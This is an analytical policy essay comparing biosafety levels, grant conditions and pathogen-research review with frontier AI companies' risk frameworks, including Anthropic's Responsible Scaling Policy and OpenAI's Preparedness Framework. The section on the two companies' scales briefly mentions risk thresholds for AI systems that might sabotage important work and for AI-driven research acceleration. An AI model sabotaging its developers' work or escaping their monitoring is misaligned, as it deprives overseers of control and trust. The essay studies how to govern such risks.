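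That argument depends on whether competitors are close behind and less careful. Anthropic partly accepts this, and undertakes to delay a model if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparably powerful one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. In each case, Anthropic decides whether the conditions are met.

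Critics see the change mainly as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions, including a delay to its Mythos model and very aggressive filtering of biology requests. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were very costly to the company. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back, but they don't answer the complaint that version 3 no longer requires it to.

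*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits company frameworks with providing a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Such laws could make the advice in company policies enforceable, as grants did for the biosafety manual. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Calvin also objects that the Frontier Compliance Framework contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

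Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and three of those revisions changed the definition of a threshold. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, appears to be the latest. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found in mid-November that the newest entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August. The policy has had nine versions in less than three years, while the biosafety manual has had six editions since 1984. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it makes the levels hard for outsiders to plan around or to compare from one year to the next.

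### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The first version, published in December 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each risk area. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the scale to two levels, High and Critical, and applied it to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could open entirely new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards while it is still in development.

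For cyberattacks, a model is rated High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

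OpenAI first treated a model as High risk for cyberattacks in February 2026, which it described as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first Critical model for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyberattack requests, and it planned to give the full abilities only to a small group of testers.

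Both companies had therefore described their highest levels of ability before any model reached them, though only OpenAI had set such a level for cyberattacks. Neither had described the corresponding safeguards in as much detail. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models and called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified them. That default is clear, but it left OpenAI to work out which safeguards would be adequate when it already had a model that needed them.

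The two companies' scales can't be converted into each other. Astra's hacking ability put it at the top of OpenAI's scale, but the same ability would cross no threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, whose thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. Anthropic may well restrict a skilled hacking model for other reasons, but customers and regulators would have no shared label to show that the two models were equally dangerous. By contrast, two universities that claim to work at BSL-3 are using a definition from the same manual.

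### Classifying a virus and a model

Suppose a university receives a sample of H5N1 avian influenza from an outbreak on a poultry farm and wants to grow the virus. The lead scientist can look up its risk group. NIH lists the relevant strains in Risk Group 3, for organisms that cause serious or lethal disease and for which treatment may be available. Growing live virus can create aerosols, so the scientist proposes BSL-3 with extra precautions, such as respirators and a shower on leaving, and the biosafety committee reviews the plan. If the team only wanted to study genetic material from a sample in which it had already killed the virus, BSL-2 would probably be enough. In both cases, the team knows which protections the experiment needs before work begins.

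A company that has just trained a new frontier model cannot look it up in a list, because the model did not exist until training finished. Forecasts and tests during training give the company some warning, but it cannot fully assess the model until the possible hazard is already on its servers.

If the model passes all the quick biology tests, the company can't rule out that it could help someone make a weapon. To find out whether it would, researchers would have to watch people use it in a laboratory, and a newer model may come out before they finish. The model's abilities may also grow in the meantime, so under version 2.2 Anthropic repeated its assessment after six months of further training and other improvements.

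Version 2.2 and the biosafety manual both sensibly prescribe assuming the worse case when in doubt. This worked for ASL-3 because Anthropic had written that standard. But the policy also called for a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. If that assessment had been inconclusive too, the company would have had to apply a standard that didn't exist. Biologists can take a virus they are unsure about to a BSL-4 laboratory, but an AI developer may have no stronger protections available for a model it is unsure about.

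The remaining difficulty is that Anthropic grades its own risk. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's experts assess the risk, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. Outside reviewers sometimes comment but do not set the grade.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research illustrates most of these problems. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident of this and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3 replaced that threshold with a broader one. A company crosses it when its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or when AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The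 doubling must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic's risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined a private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

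A wider METR investigation did not resolve the uncertainty. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The threshold of two is well inside that range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether it has been crossed. The estimate also covers only part of the definition, which depends on why progress has sped up and whether it will speed up further. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings and thought the threshold had been crossed, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

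On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told US financial regulators that the company had met it. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because the second rested on what Anthropic expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Anthropic also acknowledged in its filings that it had sometimes noticed an acceleration only after it had happened.

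Virologists classify work according to the organism they are handling, whereas Anthropic ended up classifying its own rate of progress. Anthropic was probably wise to base the decision on expectations, because waiting for the data would have meant acting late. However, outsiders could not check the decision, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and its redactions prevented METR from discussing some of the forecasts.

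Biologists sometimes face a milder version of the same problem. The researchers who made H5N1 spread between ferrets could not know in advance how transmissible their strain would become. They chose enhanced BSL-3 largely because the strain they started with was already dangerous. An AI developer could similarly give each new model at least the protections of its predecessor, plus a margin for increased capability. This would be reasonable if each generation resembled the last and the next level of protection was ready. By late 2026, developers could not safely assume either condition for the most capable models.

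### The case for keeping graded levels

Even imprecise levels can make an organisation prepare earlier than it otherwise would. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function" and argues that it worked. It says that its staff developed increasingly accurate classifiers because they needed to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, and that the standard as a whole proved feasible at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and some companies later added their own classifiers.

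This is a company's assessment of its own policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without it. Public pressure and fear of a scandal might have led it to build classifiers anyway. But the dates fit the claim fairly well. Anthropic outlined ASL-3 in September 2023, twenty months before it needed the standard. In October 2024 it published a non-binding plan for four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring for threats the classifiers miss, and a rapid response when someone gets around the safeguards. Engineers therefore had a target to work towards while models were still some way from the threshold.

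ASL-4 never became a target of that kind. Anthropic postponed the details, dropped its commitment to a deadline and then stopped defining future protections by level. When it announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, it did have a list of planned measures, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for problems. But it told investors it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it added a measure that was not in version 3.4, a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones.

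Comparing ASL-3 with ASL-4 suggests that it is better to write levels down early. The evidence is not conclusive, because ASL-3 was also easier to specify and Anthropic could meet it without help from governments or competitors. A detailed ASL-4 written in 2023 might also have required the wrong protections, since nobody then knew how companies would be using their models three years later. But a developer could revise such a draft as it learned more, as CDC and NIH have revised their manual. Anthropic suggests in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, each with less demanding safeguards. This would partly restore the graded levels it had given up.

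## Rules attached to research funding, and what could replace them for AI

Universities must follow most of their biosafety rules because they agreed to them by accepting a grant or contract. They cannot rewrite these rules whenever they find them unworkable, as Anthropic could with its own safety levels. Similar rules could bind the companies that train frontier models only if someone had comparable leverage over those companies.

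### How a grant condition binds

The funding agency writes the rule into the terms of the award. The university is usually the legal recipient of a grant its scientist wins, so its administrators have a reason to watch what the scientist does. The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on high-risk research strengthens that reason by letting agencies treat one researcher's violation as the institution's.

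The recipient must also make written statements about the work. Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist states before applying whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research or could become it, and a university official certifies that the proposal is truthful. Research with a biological agent is DGOF if the work could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. These outcomes are almost identical to those on the 2007 list that Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted for AI.

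The government can act on a false statement without proving that the experiment endangered anyone, mainly through the False Claims Act, a federal statute against knowingly making false claims for government money. "Knowingly" includes recklessly, as Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* explains in connection with a different funding rule. Whistleblowers can start a case, and damages can reach three times the government's loss. Agencies have until 16 January 2027 to add to every life sciences award a clause in which the recipient confirms that compliance with the policy is material to the government's decision to pay. The clause doesn't guarantee that the government would win, since the Supreme Court held in 2016 that labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material.

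Most of the monitoring happens inside the university, where a review committee checks approved high-risk projects at least once a year. Scientists must stop work and report within 24 hours if a project may have become DGOF research. The new outside review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work was not covered.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The threat is credible, because the US health department has imposed such a ban. In January 2025 it barred EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, from federal awards for five years, citing failures to monitor and report on that work. NIH also ended more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, withdrawing at least $3.2 billion, according to Becker's Hospital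 Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. Those cuts were part of a wider upheaval in research funding, and judges ordered some of them reversed. They showed that NIH will stop paying, but they may also have weakened the incentive to follow the rules, because a university that expects to lose grants regardless of its conduct has less reason to be careful.

### One grant can cover a whole institution

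Suppose NIH pays a university to study genetically modified cancer cells, while a private foundation pays another laboratory on the same campus to modify a virus. The NIH Guidelines apply to both projects. The virologist must submit the foundation's project to the university's biosafety committee, or the university would risk losing its NIH money. This requirement applies even if the foundation has no biosafety rules of its own.

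NIH also uses the condition to make institutions set up their own oversight. A university must currently register its biosafety committee with NIH and report changes every year. Under the draft that would replace the Guidelines, a senior official would instead sign an assurance that the university will comply, according to NIH's comparison of the two texts. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years.

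The draft would also make the condition easier to trigger. Any NIH funding, however small, would bring all of an institution's biomedical laboratory research with biohazards under the policy. The policy would cover existing awards too, starting six months after NIH publishes the final version. But NIH asks the public how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund, which suggests it sees no way to require compliance there.

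### The funding pause of 2014–2017

Funders can act much faster than legislatures. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 influenza, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on NIH's campus. On 17 October, the White House announced a pause in new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it.

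Within days, NIH began writing to the affected researchers. Congress had not passed a law, and no agency had made a regulation through the usual process. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that 21 projects had been halted. NIH exempted ten of them before the pause ended, including work on MERS, which was killing people at the time.

The pause lasted until December 2017, when P3CO replaced it. A similar sequence began in May 2025, when an executive order suspended federal funding for DGOF research and NIH issued its first instructions two days later. More than a year after the order, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that every project already flagged as potentially DGOF would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. An agency can stop payment quickly and at little cost, so it may feel little urgency to replace the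 pause.

### What the July 2026 policy covers

How much the new policy demands depends on who pays for an experiment and where it takes place:

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Federal money pays for the experiment | No DGOF research. Potential DGOF research needs outside review first |
| Private money pays, at an institution that takes federal life sciences funds | The institution must look for potential DGOF and DGOF research and report it every year |
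| The institution takes no federal money | The policy "strongly encouraged" equivalent oversight |
| The work takes place entirely on computers | No prohibition, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part |

For privately funded work on a university campus, the policy is weaker than the NIH Guidelines. It requires the university to report a privately funded DGOF experiment to its main federal funder, but only encourages the university to prevent or stop such experiments. Agencies will treat the reports as proprietary business information where appropriate, so outsiders may never learn how much of this research takes place.

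The policy warns that institutions without federal money may find it harder to get federal funding and contracts later if they ignore its encouragement. This warning could influence a small biotechnology company that hopes to sell to the government, but a company with no such plans can ignore it. In a footnote, the policy acknowledges that stopping all DGOF research by US entities will take further legislation, and it leaves the options for privately funded work to an interagency group.

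Under the computational exemption, a scientist may use an AI model to design a more transmissible virus, but a federally funded laboratory can't then build the virus if that would be DGOF research. The government will convene another group to monitor developments in AI and biology. The policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out.

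Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). For example, banned work has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, while reviewable work has only the potential for one, meaning that experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy puts no number on either phrase. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, calls this distinction critical and advises institutions to have procedures they can defend.

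Vague definitions matter more when the penalties are severe. A scientist can lose funding for failing to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly become DGOF research. Universities may respond by abandoning experiments that the policy would have allowed, and nobody would record the lost research as a harm caused by the rule.

Agencies had 90 days to set up the outside review body (until 18 October 2026) and 120 days to give institutions guidance (until 17 November). It is unclear whether they met either deadline, since by late November there appeared to be no public announcement that the body existed or that the guidance was complete. The policy is also inconsistent, because another passage gives departments 180 days to issue their implementation guidance. The funding suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place, so any delay prolongs it for researchers.

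### Who could play the funder for frontier AI

NIH has power over a university for three reasons. Applicants must describe their work to get a grant, the university can't easily do without the money, and few other funders could replace it. Someone who wanted to play the same part in AI would need to see the work, withhold something essential and be hard to replace with a rival. The candidates do unevenly on these tests:

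| Candidate | Sees the work? | Withholds something essential? | Hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government as a buyer | As far as the contract allows | Not for the leading developers | No |
| Public computing programmes | Yes, through applications | Only for universities and small firms | Not for anyone who can pay a commercial supplier |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | They see the scale of the work but rarely its content | Yes | Yes, in the short run |
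| Investors | They see finances and plans more than test results | Yes, while a developer needs outside capital | Not when many investors want to buy in |
| Insurers | They see what the applicant tells them | Not unless the law requires insurance | No |
| Large customers | They see the product and its paperwork | Rarely, acting alone | No |

#### Government as a buyer

A government contract can contain the same kinds of conditions as a grant. In July 2025 an executive order required US agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for large language models. The False Claims Act applies to contractors too. In 2022 Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million to settle a former employee's allegation that it had misrepresented its compliance with federal cybersecurity rules. An agency could similarly require an AI developer to certify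 that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities before using it internally.

The leading developers, however, sell mainly to businesses and the public, so they could refuse a government contract and carry on. The government may also use its power as a buyer to try to loosen a developer's restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead.

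Governments also use procurement to exclude companies. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of Chinese military companies, whose products it may not buy, even through third parties. Both companies develop large AI models, but neither relies on the Pentagon for its income. A company is listed for its ties to the Chinese state, so it cannot get off the list by testing its models more carefully. It can, however, challenge the listing in court. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) describes how WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology contractor added on the same day, won a preliminary injunction in August and came off the list, though the Pentagon may add it again.

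#### Public computing and public data

The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that the US National Science Foundation launched in 2024, gives researchers access to computers, data and models. Applicants describe their projects, so the programme could attach safety conditions much as NIH does. Those conditions would bind mostly academics and would not affect companies that rent or own far more computing power.

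Public funders may have a stronger position when they control data that nobody else has. Bloomfield and colleagues propose keeping the most hazardous pathogen data in trusted research environments, which are secure computing systems where approved scientists run their code on the data. Only results that pass a risk check can leave. The operators would monitor use continuously and prevent developers from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers in England and Wales already use such systems for patient records, though not for training very large models.

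A grant condition could supply data to this arrangement. An agency that pays a laboratory to measure which mutations help a virus spread could require the laboratory to deposit its results there. An AI developer who wanted the data would have to accept the conditions, even if it had never applied for a grant. This option comes closest to extending the existing system to AI. But it would do little about data that are already public, and nothing about general-purpose models that become good at hacking. Large training runs would also need special computing clusters or help from the big cloud companies.

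#### Cloud and chip suppliers

Frontier developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train their models, and they buy or rent these from a few suppliers. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, so it can notice a very large training run. It usually can't see what the model is learning, and customers expect that privacy.

A cloud provider can also cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, over posts that encouraged violence, and the site went offline. It returned about five weeks later with another host. A frontier developer would find it much harder to move, because few companies have enough spare chips. But the large cloud companies are poorly placed to act as neutral funders. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, while all three develop their own models. They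 might be too lenient with a company they partly own, or too strict with a competitor.

Chip makers have less control once they deliver the hardware. The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that it could still sell there, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model on them. The government tightened the rules a year after introducing them, but it could not recall the chips already sold.

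#### Investors, insurers and customers

Of all the candidates, investors look most like research funders. The US government already uses them to put pressure on Chinese developers. Its outbound investment programme, in force since January 2025, prohibits some American investments in Chinese AI companies and requires investors to report others. Legal 500's *Outbound And Down* (2026) explains that one threshold is specific to biology, and prohibits investment in AI systems trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) computing operations. Congress wrote the programme into statute in December 2025.

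The programme applies to all American investors, so a Chinese company can't switch from a cautious American investor to a less cautious one. It can still raise money in China or from other countries. The programme is meant to keep American capital out of Chinese technology, and it doesn't make funding depend on safe practice.

Investors in American developers receive one form of certification. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its main risks in filings, and shareholders can sue if those filings are materially false. Anthropic told financial regulators in such a filing that it had met its automated research threshold. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be accurate, but doesn't oblige it to stop the research it describes. Investors could demand that it stop, but they profit if the company grows, and an investor who insisted on a pause might be replaced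 by one who didn't.

Insurers have a better motive to check a developer's safety measures, since they lose money when something goes wrong. But a company will accept their conditions only if it needs the insurance, as a driver does where the law requires cover. No general American law requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. If insurers withdraw, a developer can carry on uninsured, and no insurer will inspect its safety measures.

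Large customers can ask for security audits and test results before they buy, and many already do for other software. A bank that dislikes the results can buy from another developer, but losing one customer will rarely change how a developer with many others trains its next model. Customers also care most about harm to themselves. A hospital has a clear interest in whether a model leaks patient records, but much less in whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen.

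#### Acting together

Private companies have sometimes made their terms hard to avoid by agreeing on common ones. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks require shops that accept their cards to follow one data security standard, so a shop can't escape it by switching networks. In the same way, cloud providers could refuse large training runs to any developer that hadn't completed an agreed set of safety tests. But they compete with some of those developers, so such an agreement might break competition law unless Congress permitted it.

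If Congress has to legislate anyway, it could regulate developers directly. Working through suppliers would still have a practical advantage, because there are few of them and they can notice a large training run while it is happening. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a limited version of this approach. It would require American cloud providers to verify their customers' identities and report certain large training runs by foreign customers, but not runs by American developers.

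## What audits found about case-by-case review of pathogen experiments

A funder that can withhold money still has to decide which experiments to review closely and who should review them. From 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH and CDC, used the P3CO framework to make these decisions. The White House had recommended such a review to other departments too, but according to the Congressional Research Service, only HHS set one up. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and a federal advisory board later examined how P3CO worked.

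### One proposal's path through P3CO

Suppose a university team had applied to NIH in 2018 for funding to find out which mutations let an avian influenza virus spread through the air between mammals. The proposal would have gone to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most work of this kind. Other scientists would first have judged its scientific merit. If NIAID was then considering funding it, a programme officer would have checked whether P3CO might apply, and an internal committee would have decided whether to refer the proposal to the department. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes these steps.

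Work needed review if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread very easily among people and to cause serious illness or death. It was "enhanced" if someone had increased its ability to spread or to cause disease. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were, and HHS exempted surveillance and the development and production of vaccines.

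NIAID's committee could let the research team choose whether to go on to department review, change or remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal. Some scientists may therefore have dropped an experiment before anyone outside NIAID saw it.

If the team went ahead, a group of HHS officials would have assessed the project against eight criteria. The science had to be sound, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic. The potential benefits had to justify the risks, and no safer method could be feasible and equally effective. The team and its university had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents. Reviewers had to expect the team to communicate its results responsibly, the type of funding had to allow continuing oversight, and the work had to be ethically justifiable.

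The group could only advise. NIAID made the final decision, wrote any extra conditions into the grant and reported its actions to the group and the White House science office. One institute therefore decided both whether a review took place and whether to follow the group's advice. If NIAID funded the project, HHS published a description of it, but not the reviewers' names or their assessment.

### Four referrals and what became of them

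The department's group reviewed four projects in all, according to HHS:

| Referred | Project | Group's advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 avian influenza could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019 |
| 2018 | How avian influenza viruses spread between mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019 |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the rest |
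| 2024 | Mainly enhancement work, with no details published | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded none of it |

The group asked for changes to two projects and objected to the riskiest part of the other two, so it did not simply approve whatever NIAID sent. The review may also have improved the first two projects, since HHS says the changes increased the potential benefits and reduced the risks.

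Even this short record is inconsistent. HHS now lists the enhancement work referred for review in 2019 as unacceptable in the form proposed. But GAO reported in 2023 that the review group had found the same proposal acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. In both accounts, the enhancement work did not go ahead, but they differ on whether the reviewers or NIH insisted on that. Outsiders can't determine which account is right without the group's assessment.

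Only four referrals in about seven years doesn't prove that NIAID missed proposals it should have referred. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the select agents and toxins covered by the government's dual-use policies. Many of those would not have made a pathogen more dangerous, so the total is a poor measure of how many needed review. A better measure would be the number of proposals that NIAID's committee considered but did not refer, with its reasons. HHS also has not released figures on how many projects researchers withdrew after referral, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

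### What the auditors examined

GAO's first audit ran from September 2021 to January 2023. The auditors compared P3CO with five elements of effective oversight that GAO had applied to nuclear safety and high-containment laboratories: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and the authority to enforce requirements. They read the policies and the files on the two projects that NIAID had funded after review, and interviewed nine specialists and an organisation representing biosafety officers.

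The auditors' main criticism was that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated", the test for whether a funding agency should refer a project for department review. One specialist said some people could take it to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. Officials at HHS and CDC agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but NIAID had written its own guidance on them, instructing staff to refer a project if in doubt. HHS could review only the projects that funding agencies referred, so it could not know which ones it was missing.

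The auditors' other major criticism was that HHS did not publish the reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied the eight criteria. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research, and that applicants' ideas needed protection. Both are good reasons to withhold some details, but HHS could have described the group's expertise without naming anyone. Because of this secrecy, even GAO could not judge whether the group had enough technical expertise. The files did show that NIAID's conditions on the two funded projects matched the group's advice.

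GAO recommended that HHS define what triggers its reviews and publish more about them. HHS took no position on the recommendations, and a later GAO audit found that it had carried out neither by December 2025.

In February 2022, NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to evaluate P3CO and the government's dual-use policies. The board's working groups heard from researchers, university administrators, security specialists and publishers, and it presented 13 draft findings in January 2023 (NSABB, 2023). Dev reported in *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*, written for the Association of American Medical Colleges, that the board approved the findings with minor changes.

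The board thought the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen was too narrow. A virus that spreads only moderately well could still cause a pandemic, so the board wanted reviewers to consider moderate as well as high transmissibility and virulence. It proposed ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, because the risk depends on the pathogen an experiment might produce, and adding a fast route for urgent projects. It also wanted scientists and universities to help identify risky projects, instead of leaving this to the funder. The board was less critical of P3CO's reviewers than GAO was, and concluded that they appeared to have the right expertise.

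In *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know writes that the board also found that NIH referred few projects. But none of the board's 13 draft findings deals with the number of referrals, so GAO's count is better evidence.

GAO's second audit, conducted from January 2024 to January 2026, examined how four HHS agencies review the risks of pathogen research before it begins. The auditors relied largely on written procedures, forms and interviews. They found the procedures consistent with the principles in the federal biosafety manual, but thought the agencies published too little. HHS agencies had sent the White House a report in December 2024 on the dual-use risks they had identified and the precautions for each project, but the public had no equivalent. Officials at CDC and at HHS's preparedness agency supported publishing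 some general figures, including how many projects their agencies had turned down because of risk.

Neither audit could show whether case-by-case review had prevented any harm. The auditors compared procedures with a standard of good oversight, but a procedure can meet that standard without stopping an accident, and nobody records the infections that a review averts. It would also be hard to learn much from the outcomes of four projects, because most dangerous experiments end without a serious accident, reviewed or not. A better study would compare safety failures across many similar experiments, some reviewed and some not. But there are too few enhancement experiments for that, and a funder could hardly leave the most worrying ones unreviewed.

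### The Boston University chimera

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study of why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease than earlier strains. They had made a chimera, a virus that combines genetic material from different viruses, by giving an early strain Omicron's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. In mice bred to be highly vulnerable to the virus, the early strain killed all the infected animals, the chimera killed 80%, and Omicron killed none.

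Critics said the researchers had made a virus deadlier, comparing the chimera with Omicron. The university replied that the chimera was less dangerous than the early strain. Both comparisons were accurate, and P3CO's definition of enhancement did not specify which parent virus to use as the baseline. The results in mice also did not account for people's immunity from vaccines and earlier infections. Omicron's spike helps the virus evade that immunity, so a chimera that kept much of the early strain's severity might be more dangerous to people than either parent. A developer who combines two AI models could face a similar problem, because the result may be more capable than one and less capable than the other.

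The word "anticipated" also made the rule hard to apply. The researchers wanted to know whether changes in the spike had made Omicron milder. A reviewer who thought they had would have expected the spike to weaken the early strain. A reviewer who thought the cause was elsewhere in the virus would have expected a chimera much deadlier than Omicron. Whether the experiment needed review therefore depended partly on what the reviewer expected it to find. A clearer rule would have required review if either outcome was plausible.

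NIAID and the university also disagreed about whether the team should have told NIAID about the experiment. A NIAID official told the news site STAT that the team had not described it in its grant applications or progress reports. The university said that it had paid for the experiment itself and that NIAID had only helped to fund tools the researchers used. By the university's account, P3CO had no funding decision to review. Locally, the university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work, which took place at BSL-3.

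The select agent rules didn't cover the experiment either. CDC had added some coronavirus chimeras to its list in November 2021, after an institution voluntarily told it about planned research. But GAO explains that the new entry covered only chimeras that combined the COVID-19 virus with the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. The Boston team had combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus.

CDC had deliberately left the COVID-19 virus itself off the list. Listing it would have required laboratories to report each time they identified it in a patient's sample, and only registered laboratories could have done much of the work on treatments. CDC may exempt people from these rules in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days. GAO recommended that CDC assess the risk that limit creates and seek new legal powers if necessary, and HHS agreed.

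In January 2023, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the study, which reported that mutations in the spike and one other protein helped make Omicron milder. That finding is scientifically useful, but it doesn't settle whether someone outside the university should have weighed the risk beforehand.

### Nobody watches all the laboratories

P3CO reviewers saw individual proposals but did not track the country's laboratories. In 2020 the select agent programme had 190 registered entities with BSL-3 laboratories and eight with BSL-4 laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service. A privately funded laboratory that holds no select agents does not have to register, so HHS may not know that it exists.

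In 2009 GAO recommended that the government put one body in charge of periodically evaluating all high-containment laboratories, but the White House disagreed. GAO repeated the recommendation in 2023, arguing that such a body could find out how much risky research takes place without federal money. Nobody had acted on it by December 2025. The lack of such a body may be a more serious fault than the vague trigger for review, because officials can't review an experiment they don't know about, however clear the trigger is.

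### What changed in July 2026

If the same influenza team applied under the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy, the review would begin at the university with a written statement from the lead scientist. If that statement identified potential DGOF research, the scientist and the university's review committee would do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before the team applied. The committee needs at least five members with relevant scientific expertise and no conflicts of interest.

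If the funding agency was interested, the team and committee would prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it did not become dangerous gain-of-function research. P3CO's reviewers could accept an enhanced pathogen if the benefits justified the risk, as they did for two influenza projects in 2018. Under the new policy, a plan may not be used to permit banned work, so both projects would probably need substantial changes.

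The agency would check the scientist's statement and send a potential DGOF project to a single review body for the whole government. That body is supposed to give its advice within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for certain emergencies and national security projects. Here is how the policy deals with the faults that the auditors and the board found:

| Fault | The 2026 policy | What remains unresolved |
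|---|---|---|
| Only the funder looked for risky projects | The scientist, the university and the funder each check | The later checks rely heavily on the scientist's description |
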